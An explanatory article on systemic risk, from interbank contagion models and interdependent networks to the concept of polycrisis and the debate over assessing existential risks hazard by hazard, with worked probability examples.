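# Systemic risk, polycrisis and the case against assessing existential risk one hazard at a time

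## Systemic risk: from bank failures to the global system

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system breaks down, as opposed to single parts of it. Economists developed the idea to explain how trouble at one bank can spread to all banks, and other researchers have since applied it to power grids, supply chains and the world economy. When one bank fails and its lenders fail after it, the first loss may be small, and the damage depends on the ties between the banks. An asteroid, by contrast, strikes from outside the system, and the damage depends largely on the asteroid's size.

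An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable loss of humanity's long-term potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of a worldwide catastrophe, for which writers often set the threshold at the death of 10 per cent or more of humanity; recovery may still be possible. Lists of such risks usually classify them by hazard, the event or process that directly threatens harm, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI system whose goals diverge from its makers' intentions. A system's vulnerability determines how large a catastrophe a given hazard causes. A drought that starves a country with empty granaries may only raise prices in a country with full ones. Critics of hazard lists complain that they leave out vulnerability.

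In a reinforcing feedback, a change causes more of itself, as when withdrawals from a bank frighten other depositors into withdrawing. A stabilising feedback damps the change, as when a high grain price brings hidden stocks onto the market. A cascade is a chain of failures in which each helps to cause the next. Resilience is a system's capacity to absorb a disturbance and keep its essential functions.

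### How a banking system fails

Many writers start from the definition in Kaufman and Scott (2003), *What Is Systemic Risk*. They define systemic risk as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts", and say the sign of it is that most or all of the parts fail together. A commentary in the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's *Notes from the Vault* series calls this probably the best definition so far but objects that "breakdown" is vague. For instance, it is hard to say whether the 2007 run on the British bank Northern Rock put the financial system at risk of a breakdown.

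Correlated failures also don't prove that trouble spread from one bank to another, since a single large shock, such as a deep recession, may have hit them all. Kaufman and Scott distinguish this from two processes that require connections: a chain reaction, in which each failure directly causes the next, and a reassessment, in which creditors who see one firm fail withdraw money from others that resemble it.

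Distress spreads between banks through three main channels. The first is direct lending. If Bank A defaults on Bank B and the loss exceeds B's capital (the amount by which its assets exceed its debts), B defaults in turn on Bank C. The second is fire sales. When a distressed bank sells assets in a hurry, their price drops, and every other bank that holds the same assets must value them lower, whether or not it ever lent to the seller. The third is runs. Creditors who cannot quickly tell sound banks from unsound ones withdraw from both, and the sound banks must then sell assets to pay them, which adds to the fire sales.

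The 2008 crisis involved all of these. Glasserman and Young's survey of the field, *Contagion in Financial Networks*, gives two firms as examples. The US government rescued the insurer AIG, ostensibly to prevent a cascade of defaults among the firms AIG owed money to. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed partly because of a run by its short-term lenders, and its failure set off further runs.

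### Why more links can make crises rarer and larger

Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 4, and has lent 20 in equal shares to other banks, which repay nothing if they fail. If it has four borrowers, each owes it 5, and a single failure makes it insolvent, meaning that it owes more than it owns. If it has ten, each owes it 2. The first failure then takes half its capital, the second takes the rest, and the third makes it insolvent. In general, a single failure makes a bank with capital K insolvent if it has lent a total of A to j equal borrowers and A/j is greater than K. In this example, that happens if the bank has fewer than five borrowers.

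Now suppose that every bank in a large system has this balance sheet and lends to other banks at random. If banks have about four borrowers on average, most cannot survive one default, so a single failure often starts a chain. If they have about ten, most can survive one default, and the chain usually stops at once. But a few banks will still have only three or four borrowers. Occasionally the first failure reaches a cluster of these banks, and they fail together. Well-connected banks then have three or more of their ten borrowers in default at the same time, and they fail too. Because the same links that divided the first loss among many lenders also connect nearly all the banks, the failures can spread through almost the whole system.

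Gai and Kapadia (2008), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, gave these proportions to 1,000 simulated banks. For each average number of borrowers per bank, they drew 1,000 random networks, destroyed the outside assets of one bank in each, and counted how often more than 5 per cent of the banks failed. The probability of this peaked at about 0.8, when banks had between three and four borrowers on average. When the average was above eight, it never happened more than five times in 1,000 draws, but each time it did, every bank in the network failed.

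In their model, a bank is vulnerable if the default of one bank it has lent to is enough to ruin it. Contagion can cross the system only if each vulnerable bank that fails exposes, on average, more than one other vulnerable bank, much as an epidemic grows only if each patient infects more than one other person. Extra links increase the number of lenders that a failing bank can hurt but reduce the share of those lenders that are vulnerable. The average therefore exceeds one only over a middle range of connectedness. Near the top of that range, crises are rare but affect almost every bank. Thinner capital widens the range, so a recession that erodes every bank's capital can make a system fragile before any bank fails. In the Bank of England version of *Contagion in financial networks*, Gai and Kapadia (2010) call such systems "robust-yet-fragile" and warn that the financial system's ability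 to withstand fairly large shocks before 2007 was not a reliable guide to its future.

In that model the outcome depends on which bank fails first. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, show that it also depends on the size of the shock. Each of their banks must pay outside creditors, such as depositors, before it pays other banks, and in a normal period it has some cash to spare. The critical size of a shock is the banks' total spare cash, so it is 10 if ten banks have 1 each. Suppose that debts between banks are large. Below the critical size, the safest network is the one in which every bank borrows equally from every other, and the most fragile is a ring, in which each bank owes everything to a single neighbour. Above it, the fully connected network becomes as fragile as the ring, and every bank in it fails. Fewer banks then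 fail if they are in separate clusters with weak ties between them, but a regulator might not consider this a success, because the other banks survive at the expense of the stricken bank's depositors and other outside creditors, who bear more of the loss.

So neither model supports a general rule that connection is dangerous, and the evidence from real banks suggests less contagion than either model. Kaufman and Scott report a simulation of US interbank lending in early 1998. Even if creditors lost 40 per cent of what they were owed, the failure of the largest borrower would have ruined only two to six other banks, which together held less than 1 per cent of bank assets. They also discuss Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest US bank, which failed in 1984 when nearly 2,300 other banks had money in it. A federal insurer covered all the losses. Congressional staff later calculated that,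 without this protection, a loss of sixty cents on the dollar would have ruined twenty-seven banks, and a loss of ten cents would have ruined none.

A recent review, *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025), finds that across the literature, contagion is usually limited once researchers fit the network to real data. *Default Cascades* (2012) treats the 2008 crisis as a reason to doubt such tests. The most likely explanation is that most of them followed only the losses that spread through direct loans. They left out falls in the price of assets that many banks held, which the 2025 review proposes to add, and they left out runs. If that is right, the domino model is the best-understood part of the theory but probably not the most important in practice.

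### Networks that depend on one another

Failures can spread between different kinds of systems as well as among banks. Power stations and computer networks, for example, depend on each other. In an example from *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), one power station fails, the servers that draw electricity from it stop, the stations that those servers control shut down, and eventually more than half of the system is blacked out.

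The physicist Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues solved a general model of this process in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), which *Nature* published the following year. Each node in network A depends on one node in network B, and vice versa. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected piece of its own network. When some nodes in A fail at random, their partners in B fail too. This breaks B into pieces, and the nodes in the smaller pieces fail, along with their partners in A. Failures pass back and forth between the networks until no more nodes fail.

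Coupling networks makes them collapse after fewer failures and more abruptly. Suppose that links are placed at random and each node has four on average. In a single network, the connected core shrinks smoothly and disappears only when three quarters of the nodes have failed. In two coupled networks, the core still holds nearly a third of the nodes just before it vanishes, which happens all at once when about 39 per cent of the nodes in one network fail. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes the same contrast between gradual and abrupt collapse.

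A single network withstands random failures better if a few of its nodes are hubs with very many links. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs make coupled networks more vulnerable to such failures, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. An engineer who strengthens each network separately can therefore weaken the pair. But the model assumes total dependence, so it overstates the danger for a control room with batteries or a hospital with its own generator.

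### The world as one system

In *The Emergence of Global Systemic Risk* (2015), the Princeton sociologist Miguel Centeno and four colleagues extended the study of systemic risk from particular networks to all of them together. They define the global system as the set of tightly coupled interactions that keep information, capital, goods, services and people flowing. Global systemic risk is systemic risk in that network. Coupling is tight when trouble in one part quickly reaches the next and there is little slack to absorb it. A factory that receives parts on the day it needs them is tightly coupled to its suppliers, but keeping a month's stock would loosen the coupling. The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "normal accidents" for the failures to be expected in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, even when nobody makes a gross mistake.

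Princeton University's *Global Systemic Risk* (2022), the slides of a talk by the same group, attributes the tightness to the pursuit of efficiency. Firms save money by cutting inventories and spare capacity, but this leaves the system with less room for error. The slides also mention polycrisis, a newer word for crises in several systems that worsen one another.

Centeno and his colleagues base their argument on five cases: trade, finance, infrastructure, climate change and public health. The cases are not equally strong. Finance has already had an actual crisis. For trade and transport, the group's example in Princeton University's *A Risky Proposition* (2014) is the Icelandic eruption of April 2010, which disrupted European air travel for about a week. Workers on Kenyan flower farms lost their jobs because the crop could not reach Europe, and Nissan stopped making some models in Japan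 because it lacked parts. On infrastructure, Centeno worried in 2014 that an internet failure would disrupt power grids, banks and transport together, because they all rely on it. On public health, he worried that air travel could spread a disease around the world before authorities could react, as happened with Covid-19 six years later. Climate change differs from the other four because it is less a network than a pressure on them.

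These examples show how far a disturbance can spread, but they may not count as systemic collapse under the group's strict definition. A collapse must critically impair the system's core function, and it must persist after its cause goes away, a property called hysteresis. Its main cause must also lie inside the system, even if an outside shock sets it off. The ash cloud disruption appears to fail the last two conditions, because trade resumed when the cloud cleared and the cloud came from a volcano.

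In *Globally networked risks and how to respond*, published in *Nature* in 2013, Dirk Helbing of ETH Zurich makes the stronger claim that densely linked systems can fail without an outside shock, even when everyone in them acts competently. One of his examples is the crowd disaster. Above a certain density, small accidental pushes pass from body to body and add up until people fall and suffocate, although nobody intended harm.

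Helbing also simulates a contagion among 2,500 nodes in which the healthy nodes pay for the recovery of the sick ones. The outbreak stays limited until the money runs out, then spreads explosively. Unlike in the bank models, the cascade destroys the means of recovering from it. But Helbing chose the numbers for illustration, so they don't show how near the real world is to such a point. His remedies are largely structural: backups that work on a different principle from the main system, limits on size, sparser links, and weak points that give way early, as a fuse does.

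Ian Goldin, an economist at Oxford, instead thinks the main problem is that institutions have lagged behind globalisation. His 2014 book with Mike Mariathasan covers much the same ground, from banks and supply chains to pandemics, but treats the gains from globalisation as worth keeping. The disagreement matters for policy because the first view supports cutting some links, while Goldin's supports governing them better. Centeno's group is wary of easy answers of either kind, because regulation can have unintended effects, and safety nets are expensive and can encourage people to take more risk.

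### What carries over from banks

In *Things are different today*, Renn, Lucas and colleagues (2017) contrast the success of most rich countries in reducing ordinary risks to life and health with their weaker record on climate change, pandemics and financial crises. That contrast is a reason to want a theory of systemic risk for the global system, although the global system lacks the balance sheets and regulators that banks have.

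Some of the theory works without them. The arithmetic of the four and the ten borrowers still applies where a part of the system has a measurable buffer, such as grain reserves or spare hospital beds, and passes on any loss beyond it. The parts of the global system that are traded at a price can also be measured. In a 2025 paper, Kalemli-Ozcan and Yildirim model trade, production and finance as layers of one network and argue that the US economy is more exposed to global shocks than the usual measures of openness imply.

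The result about dense links is harder to apply outside finance because it depends on the nature of debt. A borrower pays in full until it fails and then pays much less, so one bank's good luck does not offset another's bad luck. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that in models of production where shocks pass along in proportion to their size, the ring is as stable as any other regular network. Anyone who applies the finding to food or energy has to show first that those systems have a similar abrupt drop at the point of failure.

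Financial shocks also differ from other shocks in speed. Gai and Kapadia hold every balance sheet fixed while defaults spread, which is reasonable for a panic that lasts days. Kaufman and Scott observe that shocks outside finance move more slowly and usually leave people time to protect themselves. In a food shortage that lasts months, importers find other suppliers and farmers plant other crops. But people's responses can also make a crisis worse. Governments that ban food exports in a shortage behave much like depositors in a bank run.

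The comparison with a bank is weakest when it assumes a global threshold. A bank's losses can be added up because they are all in money, and the law defines when a bank has failed. A ruined harvest, a dead power grid and a loss of public trust have no common unit, and nobody can say how much more loss the world could absorb. Saying that the global system is "nearing its limit" is therefore an analogy until the speaker names a particular buffer and measures it.

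The comparison with banks may be too comforting, because a failing financial network can be rescued from outside. A federal insurer protected Continental's creditors from losses in 1984, and the US government rescued AIG in 2008. If the global system failed, there would be no outsider to rescue it, and people would have to repair it using whatever supplies, skills and institutions had survived.

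## Polycrisis: what the word means and whether it adds anything

A polycrisis is a set of crises in several systems that are causally entangled, so that their joint harm differs from the sum of the separate harms and usually exceeds it. For example, a war raises food prices, hungry people bring down a government, and the new government defaults on its debts. Each step spreads the trouble to another system, whereas one bank's failure ruining another would keep it inside finance. Writers disagree about how much harm a polycrisis must do and whether it has a single underlying cause.

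### The history of the word

The French complexity theorist Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern introduced the word "polycrisis" in a book whose English edition, *Homeland Earth*, came out in 1999. They held that the most vital problem of the time was the way many problems and uncontrolled processes depended on one another, not any single threat. In 2013 the South African sociologist Mark Swilling applied the word to interacting economic, ecological and cultural crises that "defy reduction to a single cause". Janzwood and Homer-Dixon (2022) point out in *What Is a Global Polycrisis?* that all three wrote of "the" polycrisis, a single condition that already affected the whole planet.

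Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, adopted the word in 2015 or 2016 (accounts differ) and used it more narrowly, for the European Union's series of troubles with debt, refugees and Brexit. In 2018 he announced that the EU had moved past its polycrisis. His usage implies that a polycrisis can be regional and can end.

The Columbia University historian Adam Tooze gave the word "polycrisis" a much larger audience with his October 2022 *Financial Times* column, *Welcome to the world of the polycrisis*. Three months later the word was a catchword at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, and some critics came to associate it with the elites who gather there.

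### Tooze and the missing single cause

Tooze says a problem becomes a crisis when it challenges people's ability to cope and so threatens their identity. In a polycrisis, different shocks interact so that the whole is more overwhelming than the sum of the parts. His definition sets no minimum level of harm and depends partly on how events feel.

His boldest claim is that no single cause lies behind the shocks. He argues that in the 1970s people could still blame their worries on one thing, such as late capitalism or too much economic growth, and so could imagine one sweeping remedy. He thinks neither a single cause nor a single remedy is plausible now.

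Marxist critics think the idea of polycrisis hides capitalism's role. Cant (2025), in *The mirage of polycrisis*, argues that Tooze offers a mass of data in place of a structural explanation. If capitalism drives warming, debt and inequality alike, a list of interacting crises leaves out their common cause. This is a serious objection to Tooze, who denies that there is a common cause. It is weaker against the definition of polycrisis, because crises can share a cause and still make one another worse.

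The most detailed account of polycrisis, *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024), leaves room for common causes. Its 2023 preprint, *The Causal Mechanisms of Global Polycrisis*, described the neoliberal economic order as undermining itself, and the published version also blamed that order for making the world economy more uniform and more tightly connected. *Capitalism, complexity, and polycrisis* goes further and combines Marxism with polycrisis analysis, using the EU as its example.

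Tooze has since become less attached to the word. In his September 2025 newsletter post *Polycrisis revisited*, he wrote that it "no longer seems so apt" for the general situation, though he thought it still fitted particular places, such as fragile states in conflict. One reason was that "crisis", a term from Greek medicine, suggests an anonymous force like a fever, while much of what was happening in 2025 came from the decisions of identifiable people, such as Trump and Netanyahu. He argued that saying "crisis" instead of "genocide" or "ethnic cleansing" about Gaza was an obscene euphemism. He also questioned whether the world resembles a once-healthy body that a doctor could restore, a picture he associates with technocrats and confident social theorists.

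None of this is evidence that crises have stopped interacting, and other writers still use the word. Phenomenal World's essay series *The Polycrisis* has covered the commodity shock from the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran.

### How much harm a polycrisis requires

In April 2022, Janzwood and Homer-Dixon of the Cascade Institute, a Canadian think tank, defined a global polycrisis as three or more interacting systemic risks that could cause a runaway failure of natural and social systems and so degrade humanity's prospects irreversibly and catastrophically. They took this very high threshold from work on global catastrophic risk, but their requirement that the damage be irreversible brings it close to existential risk. They allow that a regional polycrisis could be milder. Homer-Dixon, Renn and colleagues (2022) also required an irreversible decline.

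By 2024 the definition of a polycrisis required much less harm. Lawrence and colleagues, including Janzwood and Homer-Dixon, require only that crises in several global systems be entangled in ways that "significantly degrade humanity's prospects". The damage does not have to be permanent or catastrophic. They say a polycrisis could kill 10 to 25 per cent of humanity, or even everyone, but could also be a long decline in quality of life.

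They conclude that, on this definition, the world is already in a global polycrisis. A reader can accept this without thinking that extinction or permanent collapse is likely. The change in definition is easy to miss because both papers use the same term and share authors.

The minimum of three systems for a polycrisis is a matter of convenience. Lawrence and colleagues (2024) concede that two would technically be enough, but Janzwood and Homer-Dixon argue that analysts can handle a pair without a new word. Two systems can affect each other in two directions, three systems in six, and the eight global systems that Lawrence and colleagues distinguish in fifty-six.

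### Stresses, triggers and links between systems

Lawrence and colleagues begin with a single system and picture its condition as a ball in a basin. Small disturbances jostle the ball, and stabilising feedbacks keep it from leaving. A stress is a slow pressure that weakens these feedbacks over years or decades, making the basin shallower. Their examples include rising inequality, excessive debt and a warming climate. A trigger is a fast event, lasting days or months, that pushes the ball out. The crisis lasts until the ball returns to its old basin or settles in a new one. If it returns and the old basin is still shallow, another crisis is likely.

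Suppose a country imports its grain and keeps enough in store for six months. Over a decade, a government short of money lets the stocks fall to one month's supply, and nobody goes hungry. Then a war closes the main port for two months, and there is a famine. Neither the stress (the low stocks) nor the trigger (the port closure) would have caused the famine alone. Governments can often see this kind of stress building, even though they can seldom predict the trigger.

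Several of the stresses that Lawrence and colleagues list concern resources and the environment. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, writing in *Vox* in January 2023, called arguments about polycrisis neo-Malthusian. Thomas Malthus held that population tends to outgrow the food supply, and his modern followers blame social breakdown on population growth and resource depletion. Lawrence and colleagues reject the label. Their model supports them because it also includes debt and inequality as stresses, and a banking panic can happen without a shortage of resources.

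Even so, polycrisis researchers may be underestimating how far people will adapt, as Malthus did. Lawrence and colleagues pay much more attention to feedbacks that worsen crises than to those that damp them. In their only example of one crisis relieving another, a stock market crash causes a communications failure, which slows the panic.

Crises in different systems connect in three main ways, which the authors adapted from research on abrupt changes in ecosystems:

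- **Common stress:** one slow pressure weakens several systems. An ageing population, for example, raises the demand for health care and also shrinks the workforce.
- **Domino effect:** a crisis in one system adds to the stresses on another, triggers a crisis there, or changes the course of a crisis already under way.
- **Feedback between systems:** the effects return to where they started. A pandemic overwhelms hospitals, for example, and the failing hospitals make the pandemic worse.

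The authors add that a single trigger can start crises in several systems.

They also suggest that crises are synchronising, and compare them with metronomes on a sliding platform. Each metronome moves the platform, which moves the others, so they soon swing in unison. The comparison is loose, since wars and pandemics have no regular beat to adjust.

### Covid-19, the war in Ukraine and climate change

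The paper's main example begins with the pandemic, which put health systems into crisis and deepened inequality. Governments spent so heavily in response that they set off inflation, so the crisis spread from health to the economy through domino effects.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and the sanctions that followed triggered energy and food crises. Higher fuel and grain prices added to the inflation already under way. Poor households that spend more on food have less left for education or a small business, so they stay poor and exposed to the next rise in prices.

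In his column, Tooze describes how the effects of the pandemic and the energy crisis combined in Britain. In autumn 2022 a panic in the government bond market brought down the government. Investors were already nervous because the state faced an enormous bill for energy subsidies and the Bank of England had decided to reduce the huge stock of bonds it had bought during the pandemic.

In the example, climate change acts mainly as a stress. Warming disrupts habitats and brings people into contact with unfamiliar animals, which makes a virus more likely to jump to humans. This general tendency does not show that warming caused Covid-19. Warming also brings more extreme droughts and floods, which threaten harvests. War, in turn, diverts money and attention from cutting emissions, and a hotter climate may worsen conflicts over resources.

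The links through prices are the strongest, because they took effect within months and have a familiar mechanism. The climate links are slower and more speculative, and most of the explanation for inflation would hold without them. The invasion fits the model least well. The model can include it as a trigger, but it was also a government's decision, the kind of cause that Tooze later thought the word "crisis" obscured. The paper acknowledges that the crises are "certainly interconnected, although exactly how remains unclear".

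The example also does not show that the joint harm exceeded the sum of the separate harms. Suppose the pandemic alone would have cost the world 10 units of income and the war alone 6. If the two together cost 20, the interaction added 4. But nobody observed the war without the pandemic, so the figure of 6 would have to come from a model. An interaction can even reduce the harm. If Russia had invaded during the lockdowns of 2020, when demand for oil was very low, energy prices would probably have risen less.

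### How polycrisis differs from systemic risk

Lawrence and colleagues distinguish polycrisis from systemic risk in three ways. A polycrisis is harm that is already happening, while systemic risk is harm that might happen. A polycrisis arises from the interaction of several systems, but a systemic risk usually arises in one or two. They also emphasise the complexity of the systems that produce the risks, whereas writers on systemic risk emphasise the complexity of the risks themselves.

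Complexity does little in practice to distinguish a polycrisis from systemic risk, since the authors also say that complex systems create systemic risks. The number of systems involved distinguishes a polycrisis from contagion among banks, but not from the global systemic risk of Centeno and colleagues, which already covers finance, trade, health and climate. The concept therefore mostly adds a focus on crises under way and a vocabulary for sorting the links between them. That is useful for investigating a particular set of crises, but it is not a new theory of why systems fail.

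In practice, "polycrisis" and "systemic risk" overlap. In *The flashing-red bond market*, a newspaper article on the dangers of US government debt, Christopher Collins finds the "architecture of a polycrisis" in government debt, leveraged finance, private credit, the concentration of share values in technology, and geopolitics. All but geopolitics are financial, so "systemic risk" would describe most of them equally well.

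### Coincidences and stable oppression

One dictionary defines a polycrisis as several catastrophic events at the same time. By that definition, an earthquake in Chile and a bank run in Turkey in the same week would qualify. Lawrence and colleagues require a causal link, which excludes such coincidences. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a paper on Hungary's electric-vehicle battery industry, also argues that a polycrisis is more than an accumulation of troubles.

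Tooze uses the word less strictly. To show that the present confusion may not be new, he lists events from around 2008, including the bank failures, Russia's invasion of Georgia, swine flu and John McCain's choice of Sarah Palin as running mate. Some of these may be connected, but nothing obvious links swine flu to the invasion or to Palin's selection. The strict definition would rule out this list until someone had traced the links between the events.

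A stable but oppressive order is a harder case. Slavery and imperialism caused immense suffering for centuries, but Lawrence and colleagues do not count them as crises because the systems were stable. A slave revolt, by contrast, could meet all their conditions, since it is sudden, upsets the existing order and may kill many people. Returning to the old equilibrium is therefore not always desirable, and Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge that a crisis can end in a harmful equilibrium that is hard to leave.

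This limits how far the concept can substitute for existential risk. In the model, a permanent worldwide tyranny would not count as a crisis once it was established, although many writers would count it as an existential catastrophe. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 does not count as a crisis either, only as an acute risk of one, because nuclear war did not break out.

### Whether crises now coincide more often

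The word "polycrisis" can be useful even if it describes nothing new. Some critics say it is unnecessary because crises have always overlapped. Lawrence and colleagues agree that overlapping crises are not new. They treat the oil shocks of the 1970s and the financial crisis of 2008 as earlier polycrises, and find regional ones as far back as the collapse of Bronze Age civilisations in the twelfth century BC.

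But they also claim that the present polycrisis is unprecedented, because the world is more connected and its environment is under more strain. Air freight grew sixfold between 1980 and 2020, and the value of world trade in goods grew twelvefold between 1980 and 2022, before adjusting for inflation. These figures show that crises have more routes to spread along, but not that they spread more often.

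Louis Delannoy and colleagues have come closest to testing this. They counted shocks rather than crises because the scale and timing of crises are often hard to define, as the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Shocks and polycrises* (2025) explains. They combined records of floods, currency crises, terrorist attacks, industrial accidents and other shocks in 175 countries from 1970 to 2019. They counted a pair whenever two kinds of shock struck the same country in the same year, and compared the total with a theoretical maximum in which every country suffers every kind of shock every year.

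Shocks coincided more often in 2000 than in 1970. In Asia, the number of pairs of coinciding shocks approached 1.75 per cent of the possible maximum in 2000, while in other regions it peaked at between 0.5 and 1 per cent. After 2000 it fell everywhere except in the Middle East and Africa, where it levelled off. This contradicts the common assumption that shocks have coincided more and more often.

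The earlier rise is also weaker evidence of entanglement than it looks. Record-keeping improved over the period, so part of the rise may reflect better reporting. Pairs of shocks also become more common whenever individual shocks do, even if the shocks are unrelated. If floods and currency crises each strike a country independently in 10 per cent of years, they coincide in 1 per cent of years. If each becomes twice as common, they coincide in 4 per cent. Delannoy's team did not compare their counts with the number expected by chance, and they stress that coincidence does not imply causation.

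The later fall does not refute Lawrence and colleagues either. The team left out slow stresses, migration, social unrest and the severity of shocks. They also counted pairs only within countries, so a war in one country and the food shortage it causes in another would not count as a pair. These cross-border links matter most for a global polycrisis.

The World Economic Forum's annual maps of global risks cover more recent years, but they are based on surveys of business leaders and experts. Lawrence and colleagues point out that the lines on these maps show which risks are likely to appear together, not which risks cause others. Northeastern University's *Understanding polycrisis* (2025) argues that an era of interconnected disasters has already arrived. Delannoy's figures do not show a steady trend towards such an era, but they stop just before the Covid-19 pandemic, one of the Northeastern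 group's main examples.

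## Does assessing existential risks one by one miss the danger?

Crises that worsen one another can cause great suffering without threatening humanity's survival or long-term future. But some researchers argue that such interactions make up a large part of existential risk, and that people who assess hazards one at a time overlook them.

### What the hazard-by-hazard view allows for

The best-known hazard-by-hazard assessment is a table in *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord estimated each hazard's chance of causing an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. His estimates were 1 in 10 for AI whose goals conflict with human values, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. He put natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes at 1 in 10,000 combined, and the total risk at 1 in 6. Ord offered these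 numbers as rough orders of magnitude.

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could take the form of extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dystopia (review of *The Precipice*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). He also requires "a single decisive event", not several events that do great harm only in combination. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes this condition as typical of the field. Some gradual declines may meet the condition even though it seems to exclude them, because a long series of famines and wars could end in one final collapse, which would be the decisive event.

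Ord's framework also includes risk factors, which raise existential risk without being existential catastrophes themselves. His main example is war between great powers. Such a war might leave billions of people alive, but it could speed up work on new weapons and end cooperation against pandemics.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had allowed for slow decline even earlier, in the 2002 paper that introduced the term "existential risk". One of his four categories was "whimpers", in which a civilisation changes gradually but irrevocably until almost nothing of value remains. He was thinking of a very advanced civilisation that drifts away from its values, which is not quite what the critics have in mind. He put the exhaustion of resources under "crunches", in which people survive but can never develop further. His 2013 typology also included collapse without recovery and repeated collapse.

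So the critics cannot fairly say that Ord and Bostrom ignore slow or indirect routes to catastrophe. They can say that these routes get too little weight. Their argument, put together from several papers, has four premises:

1. Risk depends on vulnerability as well as on hazard.
2. The global system creates hazards, amplifies them and weakens its own defences.
3. These interactions matter at existential scale.
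4. Assessing hazards separately therefore misjudges the total risk and misdirects effort.

### Vulnerability as well as hazard

*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024; first appeared in 2018) treats existential risk as a product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. Exposure is the contact between the hazard and whatever is vulnerable to it. In an earthquake, weak buildings are the vulnerability, and their location in an earthquake zone is the exposure. The "boring apocalypses" of the title are slow collapses that come from several unspectacular failures.

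They sort vulnerabilities by origin. Some come with being human, such as the need for a steady supply of food. People create others by omission, such as the lack of a defence against asteroids, or by negligence, such as the world's reliance on a few staple crops. A few are deliberate. The United States, for instance, accepts the risk of acting on a false alarm in order to keep nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack.

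This premise is hard to deny, and Ord can accept it. His figure for nuclear war is the chance that a war both happens and destroys humanity's potential, so it already includes a judgement about how well people would cope. The more important question is whether assessors put as much work into that judgement as into the hazard itself.

Liu and his co-authors also concede that vulnerability hardly matters for the most extreme hazards. If a physics experiment made the region around the Earth uninhabitable, no amount of preparation would help.

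### How the global system adds to the danger

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the system's role. It adds two elements, amplification and latent risk, to hazard and vulnerability. Amplification is the process by which a hazard causes much more damage than its direct impact. Latent risk is dormant under present conditions and becomes active if they change. For example, if governments cooled the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere and a war then stopped the flights, the suppressed warming would return very quickly. The risk would exist from the first flight but harm nobody until the flights ended.

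Good evidence supports the claim that the global system creates hazards. Nine states maintain nuclear weapons, and 78 fossil fuel producers account for more than 70 per cent of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions. Governments and companies often gain from activities that endanger everyone. This is compatible with Ord's estimate, since human-made hazards account for nearly all of his total. The systemic view mainly adds the question of why people keep creating these hazards.

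The evidence for amplification comes mostly from smaller events. In March 2021 the container ship *Ever Given* ran aground in the Suez Canal, and the blockage cost billions of dollars in lost trade. A moderate volcanic eruption could do damage out of proportion to its size, because important cables, ports and air routes lie close to active volcanoes. After a nuclear war, smoke could cool the planet and cause a famine that killed far more people than the bombs had. Assessments of nuclear war usually include this effect already, so the hazard-by-hazard method can account for it.

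Arnscheidt and his co-authors trace growing vulnerability to three trends:

- **More connections.** The number of air passengers a year doubled from 2 billion to 4 billion between 2000 and 2019, which gives a new disease more ways to travel.
- **Less diversity.** A few grain species, companies and countries dominate food production, so the failure of one affects more people.
- **More dependence on technology.** Most people now rely on industrial fertiliser and machinery, and societies lose the older methods that they would need if these failed.

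The first trend involves the trade-off that Gai and Kapadia found among banks, where extra links make failures rarer but larger. All three trends also bring benefits. Trade, for example, lets a country with a bad harvest buy food from one with a good harvest. Arnscheidt and his co-authors say only that there are signs that overall vulnerability is rising. Nobody has measured whether the dangers have grown faster than the protections.

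### When two hazards are worse than their sum

A hypothetical example shows when interactions between hazards change the total risk. Suppose two hazards each have a 10 per cent chance of occurring this century, and each, if it occurs alone, has a 1 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. An assessor who treats them separately would put the existential risk at 0.1 per cent for each, or 0.2 per cent in total.

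Now suppose that the two hazards together cause an existential catastrophe 50 per cent of the time. If they are independent, both occur with a probability of 1 per cent, and exactly one occurs with a probability of 18 per cent. The total risk is then 1 per cent of 18 per cent plus 50 per cent of 1 per cent, or 0.68 per cent. If one hazard tends to cause the other, so that both occur with a probability of 5 per cent, the total risk rises to 2.6 per cent, thirteen times the original estimate.

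But if the two together are existential only 2 per cent of the time, the total stays at 0.2 per cent however often they coincide. The general formula is

total = 0.2% + *q* × (*J* − 2%),

where *q* is the chance that both hazards occur and *J* is the chance that the pair causes an existential catastrophe.

| Chance that the pair is existential (*J*) | Total if both occur 1% of the time | Total if both occur 5% of the time |
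|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.68% | 2.6% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.19% | 0.15% |

In the bottom row, the second hazard adds no harm to the first, as might happen if both ruined the same harvest. Total harm is then lower when the hazards coincide than when they strike separately, because they cause one episode of harm instead of two.

The critics therefore need to show both that hazards are linked and that their combined harm exceeds the sum of their separate harms. This is plausible where a society has limited reserves. If the world's food stocks could cover one failed harvest but not two, the second failure would be much worse than the first. Nobody knows whether something similar holds for human survival, because nobody has observed a pair of hazards on that scale.

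Adding up the risks from a list of hazards can also overstate the total. Suppose an assessor includes the interaction between two hazards in the estimate for each. If the hazards occur together 5 per cent of the time and cause an existential catastrophe in half of those cases, each hazard plays a part in an existential catastrophe with a probability of 2.55 per cent. Adding the two estimates gives 5.1 per cent, nearly twice the true figure, because the sum counts every joint catastrophe twice.

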